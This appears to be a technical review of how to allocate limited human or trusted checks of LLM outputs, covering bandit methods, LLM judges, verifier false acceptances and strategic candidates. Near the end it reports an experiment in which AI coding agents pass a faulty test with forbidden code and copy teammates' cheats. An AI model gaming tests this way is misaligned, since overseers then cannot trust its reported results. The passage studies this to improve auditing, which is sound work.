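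*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human and LLM-judge ratings to collect, treating the human ratings as the quantity to estimate and the judge's ratings as extra data. This works well for a planned study, but an adaptive method also needs estimates that stay valid when people check the results repeatedly and stop when they like. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) provides such estimates by randomising the human audits, which cover 5% to 15% of cases. In its tests, the estimates remained valid when the judges were biased, made nearly the same errors, or all failed on the same 8% of cases. A poor judge increases the number of human labels needed but doesn't invalidate the result.

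### Learning where an audit is informative

Some audits reveal little about which configuration is better. For example, if every configuration handles simple requests equally well, only audits of difficult requests can distinguish the configurations. Wu (2026), in *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback*, studies how to audit when nobody knows in advance which requests are informative. In each round, the algorithm picks a configuration, uses it on a new request and receives an easily obtained diagnostic that categorizes the request. It can then request an audit, which provides a trusted verdict, until it reaches a fixed limit on the number of audits.

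If any of four separate categories might be the informative one, the algorithm has to audit all four, which takes about four times as many audits as it would if the informative category were known. An audit plan also takes time, because cases in the right categories have to arrive, and meanwhile the algorithm keeps using configurations that may be poor.

Wu simulated 24 settings of 4,096 rounds, with 64 to 1,024 audits. Comparing four versions of Thompson sampling separates the value of choosing audits from the value of interpreting them better. The table gives average regret, so lower is better.

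| | Audit every case until the budget runs out | Audit only potentially informative categories |
|---|---|---|
| Model ignores categories | 124.3 | 99.9 |
| Model takes categories into account | 106.1 | **92.2** |

Choosing audits by category reduced regret by 20%, a better model of the results reduced it by 15%, and the two together reduced it by 26%. A standard GP-UCB algorithm, which does not use the categories, had a regret of 119.3.

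Features and exploration contributed less. Sharing information between similar configurations lowered regret by about 7% for UCB and 11% for Thompson sampling, but most individual comparisons were inconclusive. Separate simulations included two methods that used their audits on the first cases to arrive, one with Thompson sampling and one with greedy choice. Wu compared each with a third method, and the ratios from those comparisons imply that greedy choice had about 2% less regret than Thompson sampling, so random exploration had no measurable benefit.

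The methods in the table have no regret guarantee, but Wu proves one for a fixed audit plan. That plan had a regret of 138.5 in the same 24 settings.

The theory behind that guarantee requires at least about 1,600 audits over 4,096 rounds when there are eight candidate reward patterns, each differing from the baseline by at most 0.25, and four categories that might be the informative one. That is more than the largest budget in these simulations.

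All these simulations gave the algorithms a correct list of the possible categories and reward patterns. On JudgeBench, a set of real judge outputs, Wu had to estimate them from 144 trusted labels. The two fitted versions had about 12 and 16 times the regret of Thompson sampling with audits spread evenly over the categories.

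## When does the bandit model of a verification budget hold, and when does it mislead?

The bandit model fits when the results of one round of checks can improve the next. This requires timely results, features that predict the outcomes of new candidates, and scores that mean the same thing in every group. It also requires a reliable verifier, a reward that matches the real goal, and candidates that don't adapt to the checks. In experiments published in 2026, either weak predictions or a 5% false-acceptance rate alone eliminated almost all of the gain from adaptive allocation.

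### How often results have to come back

A bandit algorithm can make its next choice before all earlier results are in. In *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design*, Ruan, Yang and Zhou (2020) prove that on the order of ln ln T batches are enough for optimal regret over T rounds if the contexts are random draws from a fixed distribution. For 10,000 checks, ln ln T is about 2.2, so a handful of batches may be enough.

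Feedback must come much more often if the contexts can arrive in the worst possible order. *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that about √(dT) batches are then enough and at least about √T are necessary, ignoring logarithms. With six features and 10,000 checks, that is about 100 to 245 batches. A team can probably wait a week for results if it checks the same kind of output all year, but not if its work keeps changing.

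When a single batch uses the whole budget, no result can guide another check. If the results also won't inform later choices, exploration has no value and supervised ranking is the right method.

If the batch is meant for learning a rule to use later, the checks should go where they are most informative. Zanette, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Design of Experiments for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, plan such a batch by running LinUCB on past contexts with every reward set to zero. The predictions stay at 0, so the algorithm always picks the option with the largest width. It saves the selection rules it produces during this run. For each new context, a second program follows one of the saved rules, chosen at random, regardless of earlier outcomes.

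With d features and many possible options, this method needs on the order of d²/ε² outcomes to predict rewards to within ε on average. For an error of 0.1, that is 3,600 outcomes with six features and a million with 100, before constants and logarithms. A few hundred checks are therefore enough to learn only a very simple rule.

### How well features have to predict

Shifting checks between candidates is worthwhile only if something known in advance separates the good ones from the bad. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) measured how much advance knowledge this takes. As in Zuo and Zhu's experiments, each pull is a new attempt at a problem, and a problem leaves the pool once an attempt passes. The results therefore apply to generating and checking answers together, and don't directly cover checking a pool of finished answers.

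If nothing distinguishes the problems beforehand, the best rule is round-robin, which gives each unsolved problem one attempt in turn. Problems with the same number of failures have the same estimated chance of success, so there is no reason to prefer one over another. In the experiments, a UCB rule without prior information made the same choices as round-robin.

This changed when Bae used a related model's past success rates on the same problems as the starting estimate for each problem. On 128 competition mathematics problems, with an average of 16 attempts each, Pythia-1.4B solved 14% under round-robin and 27% under Thompson sampling with these estimates. Bae then added noise to the estimates to test how accurate they had to be. The table gives the gain over round-robin in percentage points.

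| Rank correlation between estimates and true success rates | Thompson sampling | UCB | Highest current chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | +12.2 | +12.6 | +12.5 |
| 0.67 | +4.2 | +4.6 | +5.1 |
| 0.42 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| 0.29 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Comparing the last two columns nearly isolates the effect of the exploration bonus, since both rules use the same estimates and only UCB adds a margin for uncertainty. The bonus made no useful difference on this workload. On the same problems with a stronger model, Gemma-2B, UCB did 0.6 to 1.4 points better than the rule without a bonus. In both cases, the bonus had a much smaller effect than the estimates.

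Success rates were hard to estimate for new problems. Estimates from regressions on the problem text had rank correlations of 0.05 to 0.23 with the true rates. Difficulty ratings from two strong language models correlated at about 0.8 with the success rates of Llama-3-70B but at only 0.36 to 0.40 with those of the Pythia models. The problem text evidently contains little information about which problems a weak model will fail. Taking 16 trial samples per problem from a smaller model used more budget than it saved.

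Trusting the estimates too much also reduces the number of problems solved. With round-robin, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 91% of a different set of problems. With estimates from a larger model, Thompson sampling solved 4.2 percentage points fewer and UCB 10.9 points fewer, because both withheld attempts from the few hard problems that were left. To correct this, Bae mixes each problem's estimate with the average for all problems and chooses the weight using past data, which removed Thompson sampling's loss here. If the rank correlation in past data is below about 0.4, round-robin is the safer choice. The break-even point varied from about 0.3 to 0.55 depending on the workload and the rule, so it needs to be tested for each combination.

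The models in these tests were small or several years old, and Bae leaves open whether current models would show gains of this size.

### When equal scores mean different things

A shared model treats equal scores as equally good reasons to check. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, tested this assumption on 500 programming problems from a dataset called MBPP, where unit tests reveal errors, and 5,000 mathematics problems from MATH. The score for each output combined three measures of the model's uncertainty about the text it had written. The budget was 20% of the cost of checking everything, and Yang compared these rules:

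- A fixed threshold checks an output if its score divided by its estimated cost is in the top fifth of those seen so far.
- A global online learner adjusts the score's weights and the price of checking as results arrive.
- Separate thresholds sort outputs into four groups by estimated cost and apply the fixed rule within each group.

The table gives the share of checks that found an error.

| Outputs | Random | Fixed threshold | Global online learner | Separate thresholds |
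|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, Qwen3-8B | .546 | .610 | .619 | **.661** |
| MBPP, LLaMA3-8B | .638 | .686 | .693 | **.837** |
| MBPP, GPT-4o-mini | .527 | .545 | .553 | **.610** |
| MATH, Qwen3-8B | .246 | **.384** | .310 | .308 |
| MATH, LLaMA3-8B | .608 | **.774** | .681 | .758 |

On the programming problems, separate thresholds beat the fixed one by 5.1 points with Qwen3-8B and by 15.1 with LLaMA3-8B, while the online learner gained less than one point in each case. On MATH with Qwen3-8B, separate thresholds did 7.6 points worse than the fixed one, and the online learner also did much worse, so learning from results was harmful there.

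The online learner used a gradient method called mirror-prox instead of LinUCB. It had no exploration bonus, so the study tests whether one shared score is adequate but not whether a bonus would have helped. Limiting the learner's updates to outputs it had checked changed the results by less than half a point, so partial feedback was not the main problem.

The 5.1-point gain with Qwen3-8B is also less useful than it looks, because the share of checks that find an error rises when a rule makes fewer poor checks, even if it finds hardly any more errors. For one comparison, Yang gives the checking and success rates in each cost group, which imply that the fixed threshold found 64 errors in 106 checks and separate thresholds found 65 in 101. Separate thresholds did shift checks from the cheapest programs, 42% of which had errors, towards the most expensive, 71% of which did.

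Separate thresholds can help or harm, so Yang proposes using a warm-up sample to choose between them and the fixed threshold. The rule, HGA, uses separate thresholds only if, in that sample, they do at least as well as the fixed threshold, the score's correlation with errors varies enough between groups, and the groups' error rates differ by at least 3 percentage points. At the 20% budget, HGA chose separate thresholds for all three programming tests and the fixed threshold for both mathematics tests, which was the better choice each time.

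But the warm-up sample was half of each dataset. Checking that many outputs would use about two and a half times the budget that the rule is supposed to allocate, so the method makes sense mainly for teams that already have many checked outputs. LinUCB users can instead give the score its own coefficient in each group. This corrects misspecification that arises when a feature means different things in different groups, but it multiplies the number of coefficients to learn.

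### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Bae also added verifier errors to the simulations. On the Pythia-1.4B workload, Thompson sampling's gain over round-robin was 11.1 points with a perfect verifier and 12.1 points when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers. The gain fell to 6.7 points when the verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers, and to 0.6 points when it accepted 5%.

False acceptances do so much damage because hard problems get many attempts. If a model can't solve a problem at all and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, the chance of at least one acceptance in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%. The problem then leaves the pool with a wrong answer, whereas a false rejection only requires another attempt. Bae shows that false acceptances change how much there is to gain from choosing problems well, but not which problem should come first.

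Unit tests and proof checkers often have low enough false-acceptance rates, but Bae found that most learned verifiers have higher rates than that on hard problems. On GPQA, a dataset of difficult science questions, nine reward models, which score answers, distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as random guessing.

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) presents a method that can limit the errors caused by an unreliable cheap verifier when answers arrive as a stream. The verifier scores each answer. The algorithm accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a trusted check. It also sends a small random share of the accepted and rejected answers to the trusted check, because otherwise it could not detect that a threshold was wrong.

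Suppose the target is to accept at most 20% of wrong answers. If a trusted check shows that an accepted answer was wrong, the upper threshold rises by four steps. If it shows that an answer below the threshold was wrong, the threshold falls by one step. These movements balance when the algorithm accepts 20% of wrong answers. The algorithm divides each step by the probability of the trusted check, the same reweighting as for the tax audits. The lower threshold works in the same way for correct answers. Each cheap verifier has its own thresholds because a score of 0.8 may mean different things from different verifiers. A bandit learns which verifier to use.

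On 400 mathematics problems with five answers each, two methods that each used a single lightweight verifier accepted 77% and 58% of wrong answers, while the new method accepted 16%. The new method used the trusted check on 20% of the answers, and in total it used 31% of the budget needed to check every answer that way. The bandit may account for little of the improvement, because both lightweight verifiers gave wrong answers an average score above 0.8, and the new method also used the agreement among the five answers, which the single-verifier methods apparently did not.

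### When the reward is not what matters

A check succeeds in Yang's study if it finds an error, but in Bae's if it finds a correct answer. These goals rank the same outputs in opposite orders, so copying a reward from one application to another can send every check to the wrong outputs.

If the user can also discard outputs without checking them, neither reward is right, and the bandit's reward should be the loss that a check avoids. Suppose that using a wrong output and discarding a right one each carry a loss of 1, and that an output is wrong with probability p. Without a check, the best decision has an expected loss of min(p, 1 − p), which a perfect check reduces to zero. At p = 0.95, a check finds an error 95% of the time but reduces the expected loss by only 0.05, because the user would have discarded the output anyway. At p = 0.5, the reduction is 0.5. Computing this reward requires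 well-calibrated probabilities.

Sometimes the true outcome is so expensive that most of the feedback has to come from a proxy. A company might choose one of several models to answer each customer, get a free rating from an AI judge, and only then decide whether to pay a person to assess the answer. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, study this order of events with B purchases of the true outcome in T rounds. Their algorithm learns which of N candidate rules for choosing an action is best. In each round it records the reward as

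- h + (Y − h)/ρ if it buys the true outcome Y;
- h if it does not.

h is the outcome predicted from the proxy, and ρ is the probability that a person checks the answer. This is the same reweighting as for audits of a biased judge, so a poor prediction makes the recorded rewards noisier but doesn't bias them. For instance, if h = 0.8, ρ = 0.25 and a person rejects the answer, the algorithm records a reward of −2.4.

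The probability of a purchase depends on how much the outcome would help to distinguish the candidate rules and how uncertain the outcome remains once the proxy is known. If all the rules would have chosen the same action, the outcome does not help to distinguish them. In simulations with 100,000 rounds and 3,000 purchases, leaving out either quantity increased regret substantially.

Compared with the best candidate rule, the algorithm's regret is at most of order

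√(KT ln N) × (1 + √(T/B)),

where K is the number of actions, ignoring further logarithms. If the company buys 5% of the outcomes, the second factor is 5.5, compared with 2 if it buys them all. Lee and Kosorok also prove that no algorithm can avoid a penalty of order √(T/B) in the worst case, apart from logarithms. A free proxy therefore doesn't replace true outcomes, but it can show which ones to buy. In one constructed problem, only 1 outcome in 200 is informative and the proxy shows which. With 100 purchases in 10,000 rounds, an algorithm that has to decide before seeing the proxy loses at least 12.5 in expectation in the worst case, and one that sees the proxy first can keep the loss to 0.5.

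Results on real data were more modest. In each of 22,417 rounds, the algorithm chose one of five videos for a user. The free proxy was whether the user watched for more than seven seconds, and the true outcome was the share of the video watched, capped at 1. Using the proxy to decide which outcomes to buy lowered regret most clearly when the budget covered 4% to 8% of the outcomes. At 2%, an initial phase that bought every outcome used up most of the budget, and at 24%, the algorithm had enough outcomes without selecting them carefully. None of these tests used an AI judge.

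### Candidates that adapt to the checks

LinUCB takes the features as given, but people who want to be chosen can change them. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) models arms that misreport their features to be chosen as often as possible, while the rewards still depend on the true features. The paper proves that in any Nash equilibrium, where no arm can gain by changing only its own reports, LinUCB's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The exception is a problem so easy that random choice would also do well. Regret grows this fast because every arm exaggerates until all of them look about equally good, so the features no longer help LinUCB choose between them.

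In simulations, five arms adjusted their reported features over 20 periods of 10,000 rounds each. LinUCB did well at first, when the reports were true, but by the last period it did little better than choosing at random.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose removing any arm whose reported features predict more reward than it yields. The simplest version assumes known coefficients and removes an arm once the total reward predicted from its reports exceeds the observed total by more than 2√(n ln T), where n is the number of times the arm has been chosen and T is the number of rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, an arm whose reports predict 0.9 per round but which yields 0.6 can be chosen about 410 times before it is removed. The full version estimates the coefficients separately for each arm, so that one arm's false reports can't affect another's estimate. This version did worse than LinUCB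 when the arms were honest and much better once they had adapted.

This remedy needs a track record, which a one-off answer doesn't have. The answer's source, such as a model, prompt or contractor, might have one, and the same comparison could apply to the source.

AI agents can also adapt to the verifier. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. When their team's shared record contained only honest work, 4% of the agents cheated, compared with 94% when it showed that a teammate's cheat had passed. Some agents cheated without an example to copy, including 30 of 68 who worked alone with instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and 4 of 68 in teams with an empty record and no such statement. The behaviour varied between models, and Claude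 Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

One false acceptance can change later outputs so that past results no longer predict them. Catching the cheat later helps only partly. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of the agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who saw one cheated anyway. It is better to audit accepted work before other agents can see it, and to check a random share of it with tests that the agents don't know.

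### Two cases

Suppose an AI system writes two types of software changes, and reviewers want to find as many changes with errors as possible. About 30% of type A changes have an error. Type B is new, and the reviewers think there is a 30% chance that 60% of its changes have errors and a 70% chance that 5% do, so its expected error rate is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 21.5%.

The reviewers must choose all 50 changes in one batch on Monday morning, before seeing any results. If they check only type A, they find 15 errors on average. Each check they move to type B finds 0.085 fewer errors on average, and they can't use what they learn about type B, because there is no later batch. The bandit model misleads here because LinUCB with a large enough α would send checks to type B. The reviewers should rank the changes by predicted error rate. They should still use old results to see whether equal scores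 mean the same thing for both types, and consider whether finding an error is equally valuable in each. Adaptation isn't a concern, since no further changes will follow.

If the batch is instead meant to determine whether type B can skip review in future, the number of errors found is the wrong reward, and most of the checks should go to type B.

Now suppose the reviewers check 50 changes every day for a year, and at least 50 of each type arrive daily. On the first day they use ten checks on type B, which find 0.85 fewer errors on average than they would on type A. If the reviewers treat type B as error-prone after finding three or more errors, they misjudge it about 1% of the time, whether or not it is error-prone. If it is, moving all 50 checks to it finds 30 errors a day instead of 15. Allowing for misjudgements, the trial lets the reviewers find about 4.3 more errors a day on average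 from the second day on, so the average gain exceeds the first day's loss by the end of the second day.

The bandit model fits this case well, though the reviewers don't need LinUCB when there are only two types. With many features and types, a confidence width could help them decide where to use the ten checks. Daily results are frequent enough as long as the work is fairly steady. If a cheap verifier does the checking, people should recheck random samples of both what it accepts and what it rejects.

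The reviewers should also keep checking a few randomly chosen type B changes, even if the first ten looked good. If 5% of type B changes have errors, five of these checks a day will find on average 1.25 fewer errors than five checks on type A would. But if an update to the AI system raised the type B error rate to 60%, the five checks would find about three errors on the first day.
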